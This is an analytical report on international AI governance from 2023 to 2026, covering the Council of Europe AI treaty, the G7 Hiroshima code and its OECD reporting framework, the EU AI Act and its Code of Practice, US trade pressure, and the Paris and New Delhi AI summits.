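- Fifteen Council of Europe members have signed: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.
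- Five other states have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.
- The European Union signed in September 2024 and ratified on 15 May 2026.

The European Parliament backed the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. No EU country has signed separately, so unless one does, those three must come from the fifteen members listed above.

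Three signatories have declared how they will treat private companies under the treaty. Norway will apply the treaty's chapters to them, and the EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead.

The United States signed the treaty under Biden, on the day it opened for signature. The register shows no US ratification, declaration about companies or withdrawal since then. President Trump, who took office in January 2025, rescinded the executive order that had guided the US negotiators, and Hoxtell considers ratification under his administration highly unlikely. However, leaving the treaty unratified would not be defection.

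### Breadth against strength

Many critics thought the negotiators had conceded too much. In ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, a coalition of campaign groups had asked for equal coverage of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemptions for security and defence, but it got neither. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch warned before the final session that the draft gave states great leeway to exempt technology companies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, called the text a "missed opportunity to lay down a strong and effective legal framework", as CADE reported. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

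Critics mainly argue that companies build and run most AI systems, so a treaty with firm rules only for governments misses most of the risk. The treaty also applies states' existing human rights obligations to AI rather than creating new rights, so a state with weak protections could ratify it without changing much.

Supporters of the compromise replied that a stricter treaty would have had few members. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU states preferred broad participation to an ambitious text that few countries outside Europe would accept. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued that the rules had to be binding but flexible enough for countries with different legal systems. Supporters could also point to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, another treaty of general principles, which has been in use for decades and has spread well beyond Europe. The Center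 for AI and Digital Policy, which had campaigned for full coverage of companies, called the exemptions a concern but described the treaty as a milestone.

The EU also gave up little by accepting a weaker text. The AI Act would bind companies operating in the EU whatever the treaty said, and complying with the Act would satisfy the treaty. The compromise mainly hurts people in countries without such a law, where the treaty might have been the only binding rule.

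The EU has so far gained less than it hoped from giving up default coverage of companies. It made that concession largely to win over the United States, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it. The weaker text did keep some of Washington's partners. Canada and Japan had both supported the American position and might well have refused a treaty with full coverage of companies. Both signed on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, but neither has ratified the treaty yet.

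## The G7 code of conduct and the European Union's AI Act

The Council of Europe's treaty leaves each state to decide how to treat private companies, but two other projects from the same years addressed companies directly. The G7 wrote a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, and the European Union passed the AI Act, a law that developers must follow to sell in the EU, wherever they are based.

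### The Hiroshima AI Process

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Declaration, they issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It asks developers to take 11 actions, including testing models before release, partly through independent outsiders, and reporting publicly on what each model can and cannot do. The actions also include sharing information about incidents and protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that someone could steal and use to run it.

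The code names more specific dangers than the Bletchley Declaration does. Under the code, developers should test whether a model makes it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whether it can find and exploit software flaws, and whether it could copy itself or train other models. The governments accepted far fewer obligations for themselves. They reserved the right to apply the code in different ways and described it as guidance until they had written more lasting rules. Their one concrete promise was to develop tools to monitor whether companies follow it.

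That took until 7 February 2025, when the OECD opened a reporting framework. A company answers standard questions about its safety practices, the OECD publishes the answers, and the company can update them each year. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that listing a company does not mean endorsing or certifying it. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada can advance international AI governance at the G7* calls the framework a valuable way to gather information but says it does not hold companies to account.

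OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the first 19 organisations to report, in April 2025. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, seven large Japanese technology firms and a preparatory school. Meta and xAI did not report, and Amazon was not among the 19 although it had pledged to take part. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* counted 25 reports by May 2026, so only six more organisations had joined in a year. The OECD (2025) concluded from the early reports that many developers were using increasingly sophisticated methods to find and reduce risks. This conclusion relies on the companies' own descriptions, so it is better evidence of what they consider good practice than of what they do.

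The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It has a simpler format, covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and has separate questions for companies that build models and companies that only use them. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations pledged to report, including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list. This may mean little for Google and Anthropic, because both had reported before and companies can submit at any time. But most of the new organisations are small firms or users of other companies' models. The update brought in more participants but did not add any outside check on the few companies that train frontier models.

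### The omission at Évian

The day after the launch, the G7's digital ministers met in Paris. Their ministerial declaration (2026) commended the revised framework and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making companies' risk assessments more coherent. Nineteen days later, the G7 leaders finished their summit at Évian, in France. As Tanner and colleagues point out, the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

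None of the governments appears to have explained the omission. The record gives limited support to the simplest guess, that the United States objected. President Trump's administration accepted a reference to the process in the leaders' statement at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, and another in the Paris declaration. In Paris, American negotiators were willing to weaken passages they disliked. Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* reports that US reservations weakened the text on the sustainability of data centres, but the praise for the Hiroshima framework remained.

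The way France organised the summit explains more. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) reports that France kept subjects off the agenda if the United States would not engage with them or was likely to take an unacceptable position, and that broad governance of digital technology was one of these subjects. The Standard's *France says climate nixed from G7 talks to avoid spat with US* (2026) reports that French ministers had openly done the same with climate change at an earlier G7 meeting. The leaders also issued nine short texts on separate subjects instead of one long communiqué, and none was about AI in general, so there was no obvious place for an older initiative that a communiqué would have mentioned briefly.

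The G7 leaders' main passage on frontier models is in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), where they ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks, and a group of cybersecurity experts to share information. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, also quotes the leaders as agreeing to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The leaders were evidently willing to discuss the subject of the Hiroshima process, so the omission probably reflects French caution and the summit's format more than an American veto of the code.

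### The companies' proposal

On the last day, 17 June, about a dozen technology executives joined the leaders for a closed lunch. Three heads of American AI developers presented ideas for international standards, and their ideas differed:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* attributes this to two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC. One of them said Amodei wanted the members to cooperate on access to frontier models and to trade in chips without China.
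- Hassabis also proposed a standards body, led by the United States and working with other democracies. According to *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders*, leading developers would support it and it could revise its standards every quarter.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing and provide impartial analysis of risks. He opposed Amodei's idea of restricting access, arguing that once safeguards exist, everyone should benefit from the technology.

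Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). But the companies had a commercial reason to want common rules, since complying with one set costs less than complying with many. Amodei urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter".

The governments were receptive but signed nothing. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said other leaders in the room had also accepted this, though he was not a neutral witness. President Emmanuel Macron, however, said in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026) that the participants had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share information about security, and that ministers would finalise the work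 in September. He did not say that the United States would lead it, and the nine texts do not mention it.

Several governments were more urgently concerned about the export controls that the US had placed on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June. The US cited national security, and *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) describes the order as an instruction to block foreign nationals. Anthropic complied by switching both models off worldwide. The leaders at Évian therefore discussed a "trusted partners" scheme through which selected countries or companies could regain access to advanced American models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models, and praised American efforts to make companies introduce them responsibly.

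Tom Wheeler, in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), argued that the governments should accept the companies' offer, provided that civil society and governments helped write the standards and somebody enforced them. He cited the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its standards work because countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted, which damages their access to finance. The comparison is useful, but it assumes that the strongest members want enforcement. No comparable penalty exists for AI, and at Évian the United States controlled the models that the other governments wanted.

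### Duties under the AI Act

The EU had already written its own enforceable rules. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to developers that place a model on the EU market, even if they have no office there. Developers based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU so that regulators have someone to deal with.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model openly are exempt from some of these requirements.

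Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A company training on 20,000 H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in roughly two weeks. Training any frontier model takes well over 10^25 operations.

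The developer of such a model must:

1. notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model meets the threshold;
2. evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it behave dangerously;
3. assess and reduce the systemic risks;
4. report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office;
5. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The Act exempts military and national security uses, and research before a model reaches the market. It relies heavily on developers' own testing, but the Commission can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers for breaking these rules, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models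 released before August 2025 into compliance.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act's duties are general, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that explains how developers can meet them. The Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the code, while other companies have to show the regulator that their own methods are adequate.

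Developers write a safety framework, as they do under the Seoul commitments, and it must cover at least weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They give the AI Office a report on each model before release, and they normally have to bring in external evaluators. The Seoul commitments do not require companies to show any regulator their reasoning.

Most leading Western developers had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. Google signed but complained that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories.

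| Company | Hiroshima report, April 2025 | Pledge for version 2.0, May 2026 | EU Code of Practice, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Signed |
| Google | Yes | No | Signed |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Signed |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | Signed |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Signed |
| xAI | No | No | Safety chapter only |
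| Meta | No | No | Refused |

Amazon, Mistral and Cohere signed the EU code although they had not filed a Hiroshima report that spring, and xAI accepted the EU code's safety chapter although it had never joined the Hiroshima list. The most likely reason is the threat of enforcement, since the two codes have similar provisions but only the EU code is backed by law.

### American pressure

The Trump administration opposed the EU's approach from the start. In February 2025 the White House threatened tariffs in response to foreign rules and fines that it considered unfair to American technology companies. That same month, Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at the Paris summit. Bloomberg reported in April that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the code anyway about three months later.

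Trade talks gave the United States more leverage. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The statement did not name the AI Act, and the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. Within days Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In November the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers in Brussels to reconsider their digital rules if they wanted lower American tariffs on steel and aluminium. Much of this pressure concerned older laws on online platforms and competition, so it is unclear how much was about AI.

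### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

On 19 November 2025, five days before Lutnick's remarks in Brussels, the Commission proposed to postpone another part of the AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems. These are systems that companies and public bodies use for decisions such as whom to hire or who gets a loan, and AI that performs safety functions in products such as medical devices. The EU adopted the change in 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its digital laws. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay is 16 months for the first group and a year for the second.

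There is some evidence that the delay was a concession to Washington. In July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but the Commission proposed one four months later, after the summer's trade talks and tariff threats. American technology companies had also lobbied for looser rules. The Commission's denials don't settle the question, because a government that gives way under pressure has good reason to present the change as simplification.

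But European companies wanted the delay too. In July 2025 more than 40 executives, from firms including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, called for a pause on the high-risk rules, and in November the French and German governments asked for a one-year delay. The European standards committees had also missed their deadline for the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, so a manufacturer could have faced legal duties without an agreed way to meet them.

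The EU's choice of which rules to postpone also fits the domestic explanation better. It delayed the high-risk rules, which affect European banks, employers and manufacturers at least as much as American AI developers. It kept the duties for general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on companies such as OpenAI and Google, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule. If the EU had mainly wanted to satisfy the United States, it would have had more reason to delay these duties. The Omnibus even added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse images or intimate images of people without their consent. The proposal also won little goodwill from the United States. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened retaliation against European service companies, naming Mistral among others.

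American pressure may still have affected the timing, or made governments more willing to listen to their own industries. No published document shows how much each of these influences mattered. On the present evidence, the late standards and pressure from European industry are enough to explain the delay. American pressure alone would not explain why the EU delayed the high-risk rules but kept rules that Washington had more reason to dislike.

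### What market access has obtained

The EU imposed duties on American companies that negotiators in Strasbourg and at the G7 had not secured. The AI Act requires Meta to assess and report the risks of its most capable models if it sells them in the EU, even though Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice and never filed a Hiroshima report.

However, these duties fall on companies under domestic law. The US government has promised nothing and remains free to oppose the rules or retaliate against them. The Act therefore doesn't fit the fourth step of the scale. The EU can also change its promises to its own citizens without anyone else's consent, as it did with the high-risk rules.

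Making compliance a condition of selling in the EU works only while developers want European customers more than they want to avoid the rules. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that handles images as well as text, saying the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. A developer that uses a powerful model only inside its American offices may never place it on the European market. Chinese developers that sell in the EU must follow the same law, but the Commission will find it harder to enforce against a company with few assets or customers there.

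The United States can also cut off Europe's access to American models. Its export controls of June 2026 removed two of the most advanced models from Europe, which is the strongest sanction the Commission itself can impose. European governments responded by asking for access. If their banks and security agencies come to rely on American models to defend their networks, a Commission order to withdraw one would hurt Europe as well as the developer. As of October 2026, the Commission had held its new powers for only two months, too short a time to show whether it would use them against a model that Europe needs.

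## The Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025–2026

The United States refused to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, but a year later it endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Both declarations were non-binding, and the Trump administration made both decisions, so neither legal obligations nor a change of government explains the difference.

Both summits belonged to a series that began at Bletchley Park and that, according to Time, governments had designed to coordinate their response to threats from advanced AI. France and India had other aims. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Britain had limited its summit to 100 people representing 30 countries, while France's drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. France also used its summit to attract investors and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. India opened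 its summit to 300,000 people, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

### The Paris statement

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, which produced a "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". Its signatories named six priorities: access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without excessive market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and closer international coordination (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

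The signatories treated inclusion mainly as a matter of access. They wanted to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build their own AI capacity, and some of them launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects. The signatories also listed gender equality and linguistic diversity among the subjects a "global reflection" on AI should cover. On sustainability, they focused mainly on energy, welcoming an observatory of AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency but setting no targets.

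The signatories made their most definite promise in the passage on governance, where they reaffirmed their commitment to start the Global Dialogue on AI and the scientific panel, two UN bodies that the UN's Global Digital Compact had outlined in 2024.

Safety gets much less space in the Paris statement than it had at Bletchley. The statement calls for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", praises the two earlier summits and notes their voluntary commitments. The only specific risk the signatories promised to keep working on was to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or misleading content. Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds of severe risk ready for Paris, but the statement contains none. CSIS reports that many companies had complied with their Seoul commitments, but that none presented its safety framework at the summit.

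Campaigners for stricter safety rules disliked the text before the summit opened. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January that experts called a "wasted opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei later called the summit a "missed opportunity". Others thought the summit's change of focus was overdue. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, featuring the philosopher John Tasioulas, welcomed the move from existential threats towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work.

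### The American refusal

The US government did not immediately explain its refusal, as Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reported. Accounts of its objections come from the press:

- The Times reported that the United States had stipulated that the statement must not refer to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*.
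- The Financial Times cited an unnamed official who said that the language on international collaboration and multilateralism had deterred the United States, according to The Wire.
- City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* mentions reports of disquiet among US officials about phrases such as "sustainable and inclusive AI".

None of these accounts is first-hand, but they are consistent with each other and with the administration's domestic policies. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* notes that Trump had criticised diversity and inclusion programmes at home.

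If The Times was right, the United States got one of its three conditions. The final statement does not mention existential risk, though the January draft had barely mentioned risks. The title still refers to the environment, and the passage on governance still mentions the UN bodies.

By the time the leaders met, France had little room to rewrite the text. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all EU governments had voted for it by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which EU governments received the next day, is almost identical to the final version. Where it said that the signatories had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, the final text says only that they took note of discussions in international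 forums. France may have made that change to reassure the Americans, but it kept every passage they reportedly objected to. At the G7 summit in Évian sixteen months later, France was more cautious and kept the subjects of those passages off the agenda.

Vice President JD Vance addressed the summit on 11 February, in his first speech abroad in office. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, and he made four main points. First, American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the "partner of choice" for other countries. Second, excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Third, AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship. Fourth, the administration wanted AI to create jobs for American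 workers. The Spectator's *Read* also quotes him as saying that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

Vance spent much of the speech on European law. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and its data protection rules, which he said burdened small firms with endless costs. He was troubled by reports that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said that America "cannot and will not accept that". He left before Ursula von der Leyen spoke for the EU.

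Vance said that trust between partners required "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. This left open the possibility that the United States would sign a different text.

The speech makes the press reports more plausible, but it doesn't explain the refusal by itself. Vance mainly objected to regulation, and signing the Paris statement would not have required any American company to change what it did. The administration more likely objected to the ideas it would have had to endorse, especially a role for the UN and the wording on inclusion and the environment.

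### Britain's reason for refusing

A British government spokesperson said that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. US officials reportedly had almost the opposite objection, that the text said too much about multilateral governance.

The day before the refusal became public, Britain's technology minister, Peter Kyle, told Politico that his government was still negotiating. The prime minister's spokesperson then said that Downing Street was not aware of the American reasons, and that Britain would sign only initiatives in its national interest.

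The stated reason fits British policy at the time. Britain had founded the summits to deal with the risks of frontier models, and within days of the Paris meeting it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Oxford comment, however, attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States.

Britain's decision in New Delhi a year later supports the sceptics. Britain had objected that the Paris text was too vague on governance and security, yet it endorsed a vaguer declaration in New Delhi, which does not discuss governance and mentions security only in general terms. British ministers may have expected less of the summits by then, and a second refusal would have offended India. But Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, and a wish to stay close to Washington explains both decisions better than the reason Britain gave in Paris.

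### Why China could sign in Paris

China signed the Paris statement, which Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) describes as one of the hosts' successes. Much of the statement matched what China had asked for in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, including help for developing countries and a role for the UN. It also favoured open AI models, within each country's own legal framework. China promotes open-source AI, arguing that accessibility will spread the benefits worldwide, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). The signatories also listed the 2025 World AI Conference, which China hosts in Shanghai, among the coming milestones for AI.

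Signing the statement required little of China. The statement did not require outside testing or reports from companies. It called for AI to be based on human rights, but China had already accepted similar language at Bletchley. A footnote in the EU's draft limited the text to civil uses, so it would not have covered China's armed forces. The American refusal to sign probably made signing more valuable to China, because China could appear more cooperative than its main rival without giving anything up.

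China's decision to sign the Paris statement is also evidence about why it refused to sign at Seoul in 2024. The Paris statement gave the UN a role and, unlike the Seoul ministers' text, did not rely on safety institutes for testing. China's signature is therefore consistent with both a dislike of American-led rules and a preference for the UN, but it counts against the idea that China refused at Seoul simply because it saw little benefit in signing more declarations.

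### How the New Delhi text differs

The Indian hosts arranged the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) under seven "chakras", or pillars, such as science, human capital and access to AI resources. The endorsing governments acknowledged at least one voluntary initiative under each pillar. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, for example, promotes access to basic AI resources, and the Global AI Impact Commons helps countries copy successful uses of AI from elsewhere.

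| Subject | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Cooperation on AI governance, including a UN dialogue and scientific panel | International cooperation in general; no mention of governance or the UN |
| Safety | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI; praise for Bletchley and Seoul | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI; no mention of safety or the earlier summits |
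| Rights and equality | Human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity | Welfare for all and social empowerment; no mention of human rights |
| Environment | AI that is sustainable for people and the planet | Energy-efficient AI |
| Companies | Avoid market concentration | Industry-led voluntary measures |
| Access | Narrow digital divides and help developing countries build capacity | Make AI resources affordable and available to all countries |
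| National control | Countries own their "transition strategies" | Respect for national sovereignty and national laws |
| Use of the word "voluntary" | Once | Ten times |

The New Delhi declaration kept the Paris statement's material on access almost intact and made access its main subject. Most of the other changes suited the United States. The Times had reported American objections in Paris over existential risk, the UN and the environment. The New Delhi text leaves out the first two and mentions the environment only in a short passage about energy and natural resources. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which were in the title of the Paris statement, do not appear in the declaration.

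The New Delhi commitments are also softer than those made in Paris. The Paris signatories "affirmed" their priorities and announced some joint projects, while those in New Delhi mostly "take note" of initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging something without endorsing it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration included no concrete commitments.

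In the earlier example, a developer's tests show that a new model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Neither the Paris text nor the New Delhi text requires governments that endorsed it to ask about the tests or warn other governments. The New Delhi text mentions the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, but the developer would not have to use it. Both texts are statements of principles, the least demanding of the four steps, and the New Delhi text contains fewer principles on safety than the Paris text.

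The voluntary commitments announced at the summit also had a different purpose from those made in Seoul. In one, participants agreed to work on testing how well AI systems perform in under-represented languages and cultures, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. This could be valuable in a country with as many languages as India, but it doesn't set a point at which a company should stop.

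Safety remained a topic in the side meetings. Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the international scientific report on AI safety, and the OECD held a panel on the Hiroshima reporting framework. Brookings concludes that safety persists as a practical problem of testing and standards. That may be true of the experts in New Delhi, but their governments left the word "safety" out of the declaration.

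India had removed the contentious language at least nine days before the date on the declaration. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft from 10 February that already has the references to sovereignty and voluntary initiatives and differs from the final text only in small corrections. The Council's cover note calls it a revised version, so at least one earlier draft existed. Without that earlier draft, it is impossible to tell whether American officials asked for the changes or Indian officials made them in anticipation.

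The vagueness let governments describe the same text in incompatible ways. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the endorsement as reaffirming the EU's commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". The United States endorsed the declaration a day after the head of its delegation rejected global governance altogether.

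### What the United States brought to New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He had made the same argument to the UN Security Council five months earlier. He said that rules should be local because they have to serve particular people, and that central control could turn AI into an instrument of tyranny (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He also argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

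He criticised the UN's Global Dialogue for its "general atmosphere of fear" and described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". He advised other governments against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination. The New Delhi Declaration protects self-determination, but it seems to be symbolic too.

Kratsios objected to international bodies that would make AI rules for everyone, but he favoured separate regulation for each sector. He said the public would not trust AI without policies to protect children, workers and intellectual property, among other things.

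In place of global governance he offered American technology. The administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 had made international partnerships one of its three pillars, and its American AI Exports Program sells packages of American chips, cloud services and models, known together as a "stack". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists several additions to the programme that Kratsios announced in New Delhi:

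- The Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the export packages.
- The Peace Corps, the US volunteer agency, would send people with technical skills to help partners use AI in public services.
- The Treasury would start a fund at the World Bank, and other agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, would offer new financing.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US testing centre CAISI, would help to develop standards for AI agents.

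Kratsios described all this as a route to "AI sovereignty", by which he meant that a country should own and use the best available technology, keep sensitive data within its borders and set its own policies, without trying to build everything itself. Brookings saw the speech as a sign that the United States was willing to adapt its sales pitch to local needs.

The offer had commercial and strategic value for the United States. Kratsios said that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live abroad, and that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. The companies need customers to recover that money. He said that the United States would not impose "global standards", but American business hoped that its technology would become one. Torres and Richards (2026), writing for the US Chamber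 of Commerce, discussed the summit under the heading of "expanding the American AI stack as a global standard". If enough countries build on American chips and models, American technical practices could become the norm without any negotiation.

Kratsios told potential buyers, "They build it; it's yours." But the export controls on Anthropic's models four months later showed that a country that owns its data centres may still depend on the US government for access to the models it runs there.

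### Who endorsed the declaration

By Friday 20 February, India had more than 70 endorsements for the summit statement, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, postponed publication by a day in the hope of passing 80, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026).

Published counts of the declaration's endorsers differ because governments kept joining. When India released the declaration on 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, for a total of 88. The organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The final count is therefore 89 countries and two organisations. The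 Indian embassy's list has 89 names in all because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Brookings writes that the United States "joined 91 countries and international organizations", but the 91 already include the United States.

Canada's published list of signatories to the Paris statement has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while CSIS counts 61 signatories. Of the 58 countries, 51 also appear on the embassy's list for New Delhi. The seven that do not include Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand. Newcomers on the New Delhi list include the United States, Britain, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar. The United States probably did not expect the New Delhi text to constrain its own conduct, since it endorsed the text alongside Iran and Cuba.

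China endorsed the declaration but sent few people. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, contrasts China's "limited" presence with the more visible American and allied delegations, and attributes the difference to growing geopolitical competition over AI. It gives no numbers. The summit also took place during the Lunar New Year holiday, which may explain the small delegation. China could support the text's emphasis on access and open-source AI without sending a large one. The United States had more to do in New Delhi because it was there to make sales.

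### Why the United States changed its answer

The best-supported explanation for the US endorsement is that the text changed. The New Delhi declaration left out nearly everything that American officials had reportedly disliked in Paris, and its new passages on sovereignty and industry-led measures are close to the administration's own views. Brookings suggests that the endorsement may show some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, but the United States had refused the Paris statement, which was also non-binding. The administration seems to have cared at least as much about the ideas in a declaration as about how firmly it was committing itself. The change in the text explains why the United States could sign but not why it chose to, since governments often ignore harmless declarations, especially ones they regard as symbolic.

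Relations with India could explain why the United States signed. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reports that on the day Kratsios spoke, the two countries signed a separate declaration on AI, promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Refusing to sign the summit declaration the next day would have embarrassed India, which was visibly collecting signatures. In Paris, by contrast, the main host was a leading EU member, and Vance had come partly to criticise EU rules.

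However, India had also co-chaired the Paris summit, and Vance thanked Prime Minister Narendra Modi for this in the same speech. Good relations with India did not secure an American signature there. In New Delhi the United States had already given India a bilateral declaration on terms it liked, so it could have shown goodwill without endorsing the larger text. Courtesy to the host probably made a signature more likely once the text was acceptable, but it doesn't fully explain the change.

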